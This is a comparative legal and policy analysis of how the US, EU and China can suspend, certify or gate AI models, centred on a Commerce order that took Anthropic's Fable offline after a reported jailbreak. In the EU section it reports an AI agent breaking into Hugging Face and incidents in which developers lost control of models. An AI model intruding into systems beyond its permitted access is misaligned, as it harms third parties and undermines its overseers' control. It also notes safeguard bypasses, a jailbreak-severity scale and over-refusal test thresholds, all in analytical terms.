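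The model with fewer safeguards therefore came back first. That is reasonable if the main concern is who has access, because officials could check a short list of organisations. But it raises the question of why the original order covered Mythos 5. The reported jailbreak got around safeguards on Fable, and Mythos users were trusted organisations that already had a less restricted model.

Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the technique in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding requests more often. Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June, and users got Fable back the next day (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

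The letter lifting the controls listed three commitments by Anthropic: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols and standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". Spencer Fane notes that the specific terms of these commitments are secret.

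Anthropic also publicly promised to expand the government's early access to models that substantially advance capabilities relevant to national security. The executive order signed ten days before the shutdown had made early access voluntary, but Anthropic was now cooperating on releases under threat of having its products withdrawn.

### The reasons officials gave

Officials gave several explanations, and each implied a different point at which the restriction should end.

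| Reason | Who gave it | When the restriction should end |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Foreign military-intelligence users might obtain the models | Lutnick, in the letter | "Until further notice" |
| Someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards | Sacks, in public | When Anthropic fixed the problem |
| Government systems were not yet secure enough | An unnamed official, to Axios | When those systems were hardened, perhaps within weeks |

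News Times reports that Lutnick gave no basis for the restrictions, while the Miami Herald says he cited the risk from military intelligence. Both can be accurate, because the letter stated the risk that the regulation requires but did not explain why these models posed it. Anthropic says it received only verbal evidence of a possible jailbreak before it had to act.

InfoQ (2026) reports that Sacks hoped Anthropic would fix the issue and Fable would go "back into general release". The settlement fits that explanation best, since it followed a fix for the reported technique. Officials did not announce that government systems had become safe in the meantime.

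On 18 June, six days after users lost access, four House members from both parties sent Lutnick twelve questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked for the factual basis of the order, the technical evaluations behind it and the criteria for lifting it. They also asked who in the administration would decide whether users could regain access.

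At a congressional hearing in July, Kessler, the head of BIS, would neither confirm nor deny that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House (S&P Global, 2026). Kessler said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and pointed to CAISI, Commerce's testing centre, as the office responsible for such assessments.

This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account, in which CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. CAISI could have thought the safeguards were strong overall and still considered this bypass dangerous. Without a published evaluation, outsiders can't tell. The government did not publish the letter either, and the public learned its contents from journalists who had obtained copies.

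Kessler also confirmed that the order had not gone through an interagency review and said none was required. The State, Defense and Energy departments, which can each object when Nvidia wants to sell chips to one Chinese company, did not have to approve a letter that took a model away from every customer in the world.

### Whether using a model counts as an export

Under US export law, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code, and it is unclear whether a model's answer to a user's question counts as one.

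Rozenshtein considers the legal framework plausible but distinguishes between a model's weights, its outputs and access to the running model. The weights are clearly technology, but ordinary users never receive them. A control on weights would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, including some researchers the company might need to fix the problem.

Some outputs, such as instructions for a cyberweapon, might also count as technology, which the regulations define as information necessary to develop or use controlled items. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter restricted the models as a whole, not particular kinds of answer.

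Access is the hardest part to fit into the law. BIS said in 2016 that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release. Its old position on rented chips, that cloud computing is a service, also suggests that access is not a release. Harvard Law Review calls it a considerable stretch to treat a prompt and its reply as a release of the model's technology.

Commerce's best argument that a chatbot's answers are a release is probably distillation, in which someone trains a new model on a huge number of another model's answers. Anthropic itself has warned that Chinese laboratories do this to copy its models' abilities. But the regulations do not treat sharing object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, as a deemed export, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation may not make a chatbot's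 answers a release.

The order was also much broader than the section it cited. Section 744.22 concerns military-intelligence users linked to a limited group of countries, but the order also covered a Canadian lawyer and a Japanese hospital. The government could argue that only a general ban would work because Anthropic could not identify a Russian intelligence officer among its users. That might justify a broad order, but it does not establish that using the model is an export.

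Lutnick had also cited a part of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies. The House members asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice process they said this part requires. An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before.

### Legion's lawsuit

Anthropic did not challenge the order in court, but one of its customers did. Legion, an American company that makes software for litigators, employs Canadian developers who work from Canada. On 23 June it sued the government in federal court in Washington, naming Lutnick among the defendants.

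Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5 and called it integral to building its platform, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). It argued that the directive went beyond what the Export Control Reform Act and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act allow. The latter lets the President restrict foreign transactions in an emergency but does not allow controls on "informational materials", and Legion argued that this exemption protected Fable.

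Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models* reports that the company called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential", saying it could not recover the ground it lost to competitors. The company asked the court to set the directive aside and planned to seek a preliminary order blocking enforcement, according to The Next Web (2026).

The White House and Commerce did not immediately comment. *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reported on 7 July that Legion had voluntarily dropped the case days after Lutnick lifted the controls. The case lasted about two weeks, apparently too short for the government to set out a defence in court, and no judge decided whether the order was lawful.

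SAN (2026) recounts a similar case about encryption in the 1990s. Daniel Bernstein, a student at Berkeley, needed a government licence to publish an encryption program online, and sued. A federal judge ruled that code was speech, and an appeals panel ruled against the restrictions in 1999. But the court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, regulators loosened the rules again, and the case ended without a final appellate ruling.

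A short-lived order can escape court review in the same way. If the government lifts it before a court rules, the customer has little reason to keep paying lawyers, and officials can use the same legal theory against another company.

### Speed without a standard

The case for fast action is that attackers might use Fable to find weaknesses in banks and government networks before anyone has repaired them. InfoQ reports that Mythos, the underlying model, had found 23,019 software issues, 6,202 of them of high or critical severity. If attackers could get that ability from Fable, a rule that took months to write would be useless, and even a week's notice might be too long.

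A letter is well suited to such an emergency. It worked within hours, and Lutnick could quickly undo it with another letter.

The public evidence that this was such an emergency is weak. Anthropic tested eight other models on the one vulnerability for which Fable had written exploit code, and all eight produced the same demonstration. The eight included Anthropic's own small model, Haiku 4.5, and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, which a foreign intelligence service could presumably use without American permission. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but the cybersecurity experts who signed the open letter also supported its position.

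The government's best reply is that this particular bypass mattered less than how quickly someone found it, since a discovery within days of launch suggests there may be worse ones. Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find a jailbreak that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. That would be a good reason to test Fable further, but it applies to every comparable model, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict the others.

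The order also looked political because it singled out Anthropic, which was fighting the Pentagon in court over the supply-chain label. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export restriction. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) reports that allies of the administration denied that the dispute had played a part. A published threshold or test result would have made the denial easier to believe.

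Commerce could have acted almost as quickly while giving Anthropic a fairer procedure. Officials began meeting its staff within days, so they had time to give Anthropic written evidence and hear its answer while the models were off. An automatic expiry date would have forced them to decide whether the evidence justified an extension.

Other developers learned little about what would trigger the next letter. Kessler told Congress that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the pathway in the June executive order. This uncertainty gives officials leverage, because a company that doesn't know where the limit is has a reason to agree to whatever they ask. It also makes careful developers delay products that officials might not have objected to.

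Customers are in a worse position because they don't take part in the negotiations. Spencer Fane points out that many contracts don't cover an 18-day suspension, which is longer than the outages that service credits usually cover but shorter than the absence that might let a customer terminate. The firm advises businesses to make sure they can switch to another model. Foreign customers have more reason to do so, since a dispute in Washington can cut them off without warning.

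The order may also discourage people from reporting flaws. Amazon's researchers found a problem in a partner's product, and the product became unavailable worldwide. Another company might hesitate to report a similar flaw to the government, or might be too eager to report one in a rival's model.

Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for rating how severe jailbreaks are. Under the proposal, a jailbreak's rating would depend on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. On Anthropic's account, the Fable jailbreak would score low on the first criterion because weaker models could do the same things. The scale could give officials a consistent basis for deciding when to act, but the companies drafting it also sell the models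 whose jailbreaks it would rate, and Commerce is not required to use it.

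## The European Union: designation, certification and correction

The European Union can also make a company withdraw an AI model, but its AI Act of 2024 sets out most of the steps in advance. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act from 27 July 2026 and postponed some of its main duties.

The Act does not require companies to get permission before releasing a general-purpose model, such as the ones behind chatbots. The European Commission, the EU's executive, puts the most powerful models in a stricter category and can intervene if something goes wrong. The Commission's AI Office does most of this work. From December 2027 at the earliest, some AI products for sensitive uses will need a certificate before anyone can sell them. The Act uses "provider" to mean the company that puts a model or product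 on the market, which is usually the developer.

### General-purpose models with systemic risk

Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If the model poses a "systemic risk", the provider must also test it for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These risks include cyberattacks, help with biological weapons and loss of control over the model, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*.

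Article 51 puts a model in this category if it has "high-impact capabilities", and presumes that it does if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of California's threshold. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) is a copy of the whole Act with the July changes marked.

A developer can estimate the training compute before it starts. For each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data, training takes about six operations per parameter. Running the model takes two of these, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more. Suppose a company plans a model with 400 billion parameters and wants to train it on 20 trillion tokens:

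6 × (4 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP

This training run would use nearly five times the EU threshold of 10^25 operations, but less than half of California's. The model would pass the EU threshold after about 4.2 trillion tokens, a fifth of the way through training. Ten thousand chips, each performing a thousand trillion operations a second, would reach that point on the twelfth day of an eight-week run.

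Under the European Commission's text of *Article 52*, the company must notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets the condition or the company learns that it will. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* explains that the second trigger exists because companies plan large training runs carefully and reserve the computing power in advance. The two weeks would therefore probably begin before training starts.

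With its notification, the company can argue that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. For instance, a developer whose training run went badly might show that its model is weaker than many smaller ones. The company has to prove its case. The Commission rejects arguments it finds insufficiently substantiated, and the model then remains classified as posing systemic risk. Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's answer and does not suspend the company's duties in the meantime.

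The Commission can designate a model below the compute threshold by decision, but it must justify doing so using criteria that include the model's size, training data, benchmark results and the number of businesses that use it. This lets the Commission designate powerful models that needed less compute.

The Commission can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts it appointed to advise the AI Office. They are mostly academics and serve renewable two-year terms. Its members include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Markus Anderljung, the lead author of the 2023 licensing proposal.

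The panel can issue a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for the stricter category. The European Commission's text of *Article 90* requires the alert to describe the facts and give reasons. The panel's rules, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025), also require a simple majority of the members, or 31 of the 60. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to act, according to Stieffatre's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office*.

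The majority rule prevents a few worried experts from issuing an alert that could seriously damage a company even if it were unfounded. But it also requires a handful of specialists who have spotted a real danger to first persuade dozens of colleagues from other fields. An alert doesn't bind the Commission, which may look into the matter and do nothing. On 9 October 2026 the panel held a special meeting about incidents in which developers had lost control of models. The Commission's description of the meeting does not mention an alert.

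A company can ask the Commission to reassess a designation, but only after six months and with new, objective and detailed reasons. If the Commission keeps the designation, the company must wait another six months to ask again. By then it may well have replaced the model. Only models that the Commission designated by decision can be reassessed this way, so a company whose model crossed the compute threshold would probably have to sue if it had failed to rebut the presumption.

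The Commission must publish a list of the models in the category, leaving out trade secrets. A European hospital should therefore be able to find out which models are subject to the stricter duties.

### Products that need a certificate

Certification applies to high-risk AI systems, which are finished products whose errors could endanger people's safety or rights. Some are safety components of products that the EU already regulates, such as medical devices and lifts. Others are for uses that the EU lists as sensitive.

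| Type of system | Who assesses it before sale | Rules apply from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Most listed uses, such as screening job applicants or scoring borrowers | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Listed biometric uses, such as identifying people from camera footage | The provider if it has fully applied recognised standards, otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Whoever the law on that product requires, often a notified body | 2 August 2028 |

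A notified body is a private or public organisation that an EU country has authorised to certify products. Most providers of listed systems will never deal with one. A company that makes software for screening job applicants, for example, will check its own product against the Act, sign a declaration that it complies and register it in an EU database. If the company is careless or dishonest, a regulator can find out only after employers have started using the software. The alternative would be outside certification for every such product, but Europe may not have enough certifiers even for the products that need one now.

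The EU treats biometric systems more strictly, though their providers can avoid outside assessment by fully applying harmonised standards, the technical standards that the EU recognises as a way to comply. These standards are late, and until they appear or the Commission writes substitutes, providers will need a notified body to assess their systems. If the customer is a police, immigration or asylum authority, a public regulator does the assessment instead.

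The Omnibus settled a dispute about AI in regulated products by establishing that adding AI does not make outside certification compulsory. A manufacturer that could assess its own product before can still do so, but it must apply standards that also cover the AI requirements.

### How a notified body decides

A company that wants a certificate for software that identifies people from camera footage can choose any notified body designated for that kind of system, but must declare that it has not made the same application to another. The body examines how the company manages quality and then studies the technical documentation. It can inspect the training data and run its own tests if the company's evidence is insufficient. It gets access to the trained model only if every other reasonable way of checking has failed.

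If the body refuses a certificate, it must give detailed reasons. If the training data is the problem, the company has to retrain the system before applying again, which could cost far more than the assessment. A certificate lasts up to four years for a biometric system and up to five for AI in a regulated product. The body can suspend or withdraw a certificate if the system stops meeting the requirements and the company fails to fix the problem in time.

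Article 44 requires an appeal procedure against notified bodies' decisions but does not specify who hears the appeal or how quickly. A body could therefore comply by having its own committee review the decision. Notified bodies must tell each other about refusals, so an applicant cannot hide a refusal when it applies to another body.

The bodies that certify AI systems need authorisation from a notifying authority in their own country. They must be independent of the companies they assess, may not advise those companies, and need enough skilled staff of their own to judge the work they subcontract. The authority then notifies the Commission and the other EU countries, which have two weeks to object if the body is formally accredited and two months if it is not. Each designation lists the kinds of AI the body may assess. Under the codes the Omnibus introduced, a body approved only for software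 that processes text could not certify a face-recognition system.

If the national authority has reason to doubt a body's competence, it must investigate and hear the body's views. If it finds a failure, it must restrict, suspend or withdraw the designation, depending on how serious the failure is. The Commission can also investigate, and can suspend or withdraw the designation itself if the national authority fails to act. Certificates from a body that has lost its designation can stay valid for nine months if the national authority confirms there is no risk and another body takes over responsibility for them. This allows a hospital, for example, to keep using a diagnostic tool after its certifier loses its designation.

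### Whether there are enough certifiers

The EU's institutions admit that the system is not ready. The Commission's Omnibus proposal reported delays in designating both national authorities and certifiers. In the final text, the European Parliament and Council postponed the high-risk rules by sixteen months for the listed uses and a year for products, citing delays in standards and in setting up national authorities.

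These delays compound each other because more providers of biometric systems need a notified body when there are no standards, and a country without a notifying authority cannot authorise one. Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations* describes the same problem for medical devices, where some countries were behind in appointing the authorities that approve certifiers. The Omnibus gives no count of the bodies already designated for AI, so the size of the shortage is hard to judge.

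The Omnibus has two remedies. A body can now apply once for approval under both the AI Act and the law on the products it certifies, where that law allows it. Bodies that already certify products such as medical devices can also assess the AI in them under their existing approval, if that approval covered independence and staff competence. They must still apply for approval under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

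The second remedy is a temporary power that, according to the preamble, lasts 18 months from July 2026. It may help less than it seems to, because it would end about six months before the duties for AI in products begin. It will mostly benefit manufacturers who want certificates early. Unless the authorities process the new applications quickly, the queue could be longest just when certification becomes compulsory.

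### Correcting a general-purpose model

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can begin with what the Act calls a structured dialogue, essentially a series of meetings, and many cases will probably end there.

The EU's AI Office can demand documents from the provider of an AI model. *Article 91* of the AI Act requires each request to state its legal basis, its purpose, the information sought, the deadline and the possible fines. The office can then evaluate the model itself, after consulting a board of national representatives, if the documents are not enough to judge whether the provider complies or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk.

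*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, describes how such an evaluation works. The Commission can ask for the source code, the model's weights and every level of access that the provider's employees have. It can also require the provider to stop logging what the evaluators do, which keeps the test questions secret.

The Commission can hire outside experts for the evaluation. It must consider whether they share owners, managers or staff with an AI provider, and whether they have had a contract with one in at least the previous twelve months. The provider can object to an expert in writing. If the objection clearly proves that the expert is not qualified or not independent, the Commission may end the appointment.

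Under *Article 93*, as published by the European Commission, the Commission can then request that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall it. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers commitments during its dialogue with the Commission, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

The Commission can require risk reduction only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk. The article sets a looser condition for withdrawal, the harsher measure, which need only be necessary and appropriate. A court would surely expect strong evidence for a withdrawal, since EU law generally requires measures to be proportionate, but the article doesn't require it.

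The word "request" also understates the power behind it. A provider that ignores one risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's text of *Article 101*. For a company with an annual turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. Some developers might accept a fine of that size to keep a successful model on sale.

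The implementing regulation also lets the Commission order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest. These measures can include keeping a model off the market. The Commission needs only a prima facie finding, meaning that on first examination the provider seems to have broken the Act.

This is the closest European equivalent of the letter that shut down Fable, and a provider could contest its legal basis. Articles 91 to 93 do not mention interim measures. The Commission adopted the regulation under provisions that let it set the details of evaluations and fine proceedings, and a provider could argue that a power to block a model is more than a detail. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already allows it to restrict a model, and that the regulation only sets out how it would do so in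 an emergency.

### Correcting other AI systems

The AI Office oversees a finished product built on a model if the same company made both, as with most well-known chatbots, or if the product is part of a very large online platform. National regulators oversee nearly everything else, and countries have organised them differently. In Cyprus a single commissioner authorises certifiers and polices the market, while Finland has divided the work among existing agencies, according to the Future of Life Institute.

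Suppose a German regulator suspects that a recruitment tool discriminates against older applicants. It evaluates the tool and, if it finds a breach, can require the company to correct, withdraw or recall the tool within at most 15 working days. If the company does nothing, the regulator can ban the tool in Germany and must inform the other EU countries and the Commission. If nobody objects within three months, the ban counts as justified and the other countries must take similar steps. If somebody objects, the Commission decides within six months whether the ban was justified.

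The AI Office has most of a national regulator's powers over the products it supervises. It can enter offices, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. Where national law requires a judge's permission for an inspection, the judge can check that the inspection is neither arbitrary nor excessive but cannot question whether it is necessary. Articles 91 to 93 do not let the Commission search the premises of a model's provider, so it has stronger powers to investigate a developer's chatbot than the model inside it.

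A German regulator worried about one of these chatbots has to ask the AI Office to act. The Office then has four months to take up the case or explain why it won't.

### The right to be heard

A company that faces one of these measures has rights under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019), a general law on product safety checks. Article 18 requires the authority to give the company at least 10 working days to respond before it makes a decision. The authority must then send the company its decision without delay, state the exact grounds for it and explain how to challenge it.

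If the matter is too urgent to hear the company first, the authority can act, but it must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review its decision. Article 94 of the AI Act also gives these rights to providers of general-purpose models (Springlex, 2024), and the Omnibus extended them to the companies whose products the AI Office supervises.

The Commission could therefore probably remove a model lawfully as fast as the US Commerce Department removed Fable. But it would have to give its grounds in writing from the start, and the company could insist on a hearing and a review within days or weeks. In the Fable case, Anthropic received only verbal evidence and no fixed date for a review.

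Providers have stronger protection when they face a fine. Before imposing one, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings. The provider has at least 21 days to reply in writing and can ask for more time. The reply can be no longer than 50 pages, not counting evidence. The provider can see every document mentioned in the findings, with business secrets blacked out. Its outside lawyers and experts can usually see the rest of the file without redactions, but may not show it to their client. Neither the provider nor these advisers can see the Commission's internal papers.

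These rules put into practice the right to good administration in Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. That article requires EU institutions to handle a person's affairs impartially, fairly and within a reasonable time. They must also hear anyone before taking an individual measure that would harm them, give people access to their files and give reasons for decisions. The right matters most where the AI Act does not specify a procedure. For example, Article 52 does not mention a hearing before the Commission designates a model on its own initiative, but the Charter would require one.

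A provider can challenge a Commission decision in the EU's General Court, normally within two months, and can then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. Suing doesn't suspend the decision, though the court can suspend it if the case is urgent. For fines, the court has unlimited jurisdiction, which means it can decide the right amount itself and cancel, reduce or increase the fine. For other decisions, including a withdrawal, it only examines whether the Commission acted lawfully. Companies challenge national regulators in national courts, which can refer questions of EU law to the Court of Justice.

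Customers have a weaker position. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) describes how a business that builds a product on someone else's model can complain to the Commission that the model's provider is breaking the rules. If the complaint leads to formal proceedings, the business can comment before the Commission closes them. But only the model's provider has a right to a hearing before a withdrawal. To sue, a customer would have to show that the decision concerned it directly and individually. EU courts interpret that test narrowly, so they might dismiss a case from a European company in Legion's position without considering its merits.

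### What the Commission has done since August

In July 2026, just before the new powers took effect, an AI agent running on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, quotes an association of small technology companies complaining that "Europe's response to it has been silence".

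The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information a few weeks later. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. One went to developers and covered safety, security, outside evaluations and post-release monitoring. The Commission did not name the recipients, but its Executive Vice-President, Henna Virkkunen, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data or joined informal talks with the AI Office.

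Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August and adds that they were titled "Simple request for information". That title could mislead a recipient, because a company may decline to answer a simple request when the AI Office investigates a product. Article 91, which covers models, does not distinguish simple requests from other requests, and a provider that fails to answer can be fined.

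When a journalist asked about incidents involving OpenAI's agents on 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). He also said that the Act was fully enforced, which was true of the rules for general-purpose models but not of the postponed rules for high-risk systems. The Commission does not appear to have restricted a model or fined a provider under the Act.

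### Speed and impartiality

The obvious criticism is that the process is too slow. The certification rules will start applying more than three years after the Act became law. For general-purpose models, the deadlines mostly bind the company, which has two weeks to notify the Commission and a fixed time to answer each request. The Commission's only time limit for an evaluation or a fine is a five-year limitation period that restarts whenever it takes a new step, so a model could be obsolete before its evaluation ends.

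Defenders can point out that the formal steps need not come first. Developers know that the Commission can fine them and demand their models' weights, so many will fix a problem during the dialogue. If the dialogue fails, interim measures could take effect at once. This argument is reasonable but untested, and it depends on the Commission's willingness to use its powers. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a research organisation, told Soares that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably set the tone for years, and the Commission has started cautiously.

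Political pressure may be one reason. After the Commission announced a fine of €890 million against Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened consequences. Most of the developers whose models could need correcting are American, so a decision to withdraw one of their models would also involve trade relations with the United States.

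That makes the second criticism more serious: the Commission investigates a company, decides whether it broke the law and sets the fine. Officials who have spent a year building a case are unlikely to be the best judges of its weaknesses. The implementing regulation does not require different staff to take over before the decision. It also lets companies respond only in writing, whereas in EU competition cases they can ask for an oral hearing run by an independent hearing officer.

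The usual answer, that the courts supply the impartial judge, is much more convincing for fines than for withdrawals. The court can reconsider the amount of a fine from the beginning, and a company that wins gets its money back. If the Commission orders a model withdrawn, the court does not decide afresh whether the model was dangerous, and its ruling may come too late to help. The provider's best chance would be to ask the court to suspend the decision immediately, but it would have to show serious and irreparable harm, which judges often find lacking when the loss is financial.

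Outside experts and the scientific panel help somewhat, since they do not work for the Commission and a company can compare their conclusions with the Commission's. But the Commission chooses the experts, appointed the panel and may disregard the advice of both. An oral hearing before an official who had not worked on the case would be an easy improvement, and the Commission could add one by amending its own regulation.

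## China: filing before public release

A company that wants to offer its own chatbot to the Chinese public must submit a filing and wait for officials to accept it. The main rules are in the *Interim Measures for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service Management* (2023), which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, issued jointly with six other bodies.

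### Which services must file

An April 2023 draft would have made every provider apply for a security assessment before offering generative AI to the public. The final Measures require one only for services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities", according to the Library of Congress (2023). Kawashima Fujio of Kobe University, in *中国生成AI規制における「規制と技術革新」の均衡点* (2025), describes the final text as an abrupt turn from heavy control towards innovation. The change may matter less for chatbots than it seems, because the quoted phrase is vague enough to cover almost any chatbot open to the public.

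A company's obligations depend on how it uses the model, according to Mondaq's business guide *企业AI备案了吗？*. A company that trains its own model, or runs an open model that nobody has filed, must generally file with the CAC. If its app only calls a model that another company has filed, it registers the app with the local internet office instead. A tool for the company's own staff requires neither filing nor registration.

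Fine-tuning is harder to classify. A model that has been retrained enough must be filed instead of registered, but no published rule sets the threshold. A bank that adapts a filed model for its customers may therefore not know which procedure applies.

### The tests

Applicants test their own services and submit a report. The current test standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. It is formally a recommended standard, but its stated purposes include supporting the filing system, so applicants have good reason to follow it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published an English translation, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in 2026.

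The standard lists 31 risks. It classes eight as violations of "socialist core values", including subversion, separatism, terrorism and pornography. Nine are kinds of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as copyright infringement, and seven concern other people's rights, such as privacy. The last two, inaccurate and unreliable content, apply to sensitive services such as medical advice.

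| What the company checks | Minimum amount | Result required |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Generated content | Bank of 2,000 questions | At least 90% of sampled answers free of all 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | Bank of 500, of which 300 are tested | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | Bank of 500, of which 300 are tested | At most 5% refused |
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable |
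| Training data, by software | 10% of each type | At least 98% acceptable |

To pass, according to Tech Jacks Solutions, a chatbot can answer at most 15 of the 300 questions it should refuse, and refuse at most 15 of the 300 it should answer. The questions it should answer must cover China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", so a company can't pass by making its chatbot avoid politics altogether.

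Companies must update both sets of questions at least monthly. They must also keep a library of at least 10,000 keywords and update it weekly. They may not train on data from a website or other source if more than 5% of a sample from it is "illegal and unhealthy".

The weakness of these tests is that the company writes the questions. The standard specifies how many questions each risk needs but not how difficult they must be, so a company can get a better score by writing easier questions. Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek helped draft the standard. Their involvement probably made the tests more practical, but it also gave companies that need filings a say in the tests they must pass.

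### From the provincial office to the public list

The company applies through its provincial internet office, which forwards the application to the CAC, according to the Guangzhou government's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*. The CAC gives each accepted service a number and publishes it on a list. Other national bodies may also take part. The Beijing government's *Beijing's First Foreign-Invested Enterprise's Large Model Passes State Filing* (2025) reports that a Mercedes-Benz voice assistant passed "the review of multiple national authorities" after Beijing's officials recommended it.

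By 31 October 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) had accepted 1,245 services, and local offices had registered another 955 apps and functions that use filed models, according to the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The CAC accepted 133 services in September and October, about 66 a month. In 2025 it accepted 446, about 37 a month, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The CAC's notice does not give the number of refusals, so outsiders cannot calculate what share of applicants succeed.

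In Beijing, individual guidance from officials cut the average filing time from four months to two, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). Some applicants may wait much longer. The CAC accepted Apple's AI service for iPhones on 8 July 2026, and the filing number in IT之家's *苹果 iPhone 15 Pro 及后续机型国行版备案大模型编号* (2026) contains the digits 20250616. If those digits are the application date, Apple waited nearly 13 months.

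Companies must display the filing or registration number of the model they use, which helps users and app stores recognise unfiled services. A national campaign that began in April 2026 targeted missing filings among other violations, and officials acted against more than 14,000 websites, apps and AI agents in its first phase, according to Mondaq's guide.

### A filing or a licence

China's Administrative Licensing Law defines a licence as permission that an authority grants, after examining an application, to carry out a particular activity. An authority that refuses a licence must give its reasons in writing and tell the applicant how to challenge the decision. It normally has 20 working days to decide, with a possible extension of ten. It must hold a hearing in some cases, such as when other rules require one. It must offer a hearing when a licence directly affects major interests of both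 the applicant and someone else.

If the model filing is not a licence, that law does not require the CAC to give applicants any of this. The Measures refer companies to the filing procedure in a 2022 regulation on recommendation algorithms, under which a company files within ten working days after its service starts. Officials have 30 working days to accept complete documents, or to reject incomplete ones with reasons. This is a filing in the ordinary sense, because the service is already running. The filing for large models is a separate step before launch, although the article of the Measures that officials cite for it does not expressly require companies to wait.

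Chinese legal scholars disagree about what a filing is. Wang Youhai (王由海), in *行政备案的实践类型与法治化路径* (2023), argues that a true filing forbids nothing and only requires people to give the authorities information. Wang says that filings lack proper procedures and criticises "filing-style licences" as an abuse that harms businesses. Wang was writing about filings in general, before the Measures existed, but the description fits the model filing well.

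Liu Tianlong (刘田龙), in *算法推荐服务提供者备案义务的困境检视与制度完善* (2025), argues that filing an algorithm is only a "factual act", which does not itself change anyone's legal rights. If the same were true of the model filing, a court would have little to review. Liu's argument is stronger for recommendation algorithms, which companies file after launch, than for chatbots that cannot launch without a filing number.

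The article *生成式人工智能算法备案的现状检视与路向探索* focuses on the procedure for generative AI filings. It recommends that authorities have a clear duty to accept documents, tell companies what to correct and use better review standards for different kinds of service. These reforms would give applicants some of the licensing law's protections without settling whether the filing is a licence.

English-language descriptions tend to treat the system as licensing. The Beijing government called the Mercedes-Benz model "approved for operation", and The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) refers to "a licencing regime". Calling it licensing is right in substance, because a company that launches its own public chatbot without a filing risks losing the chatbot.

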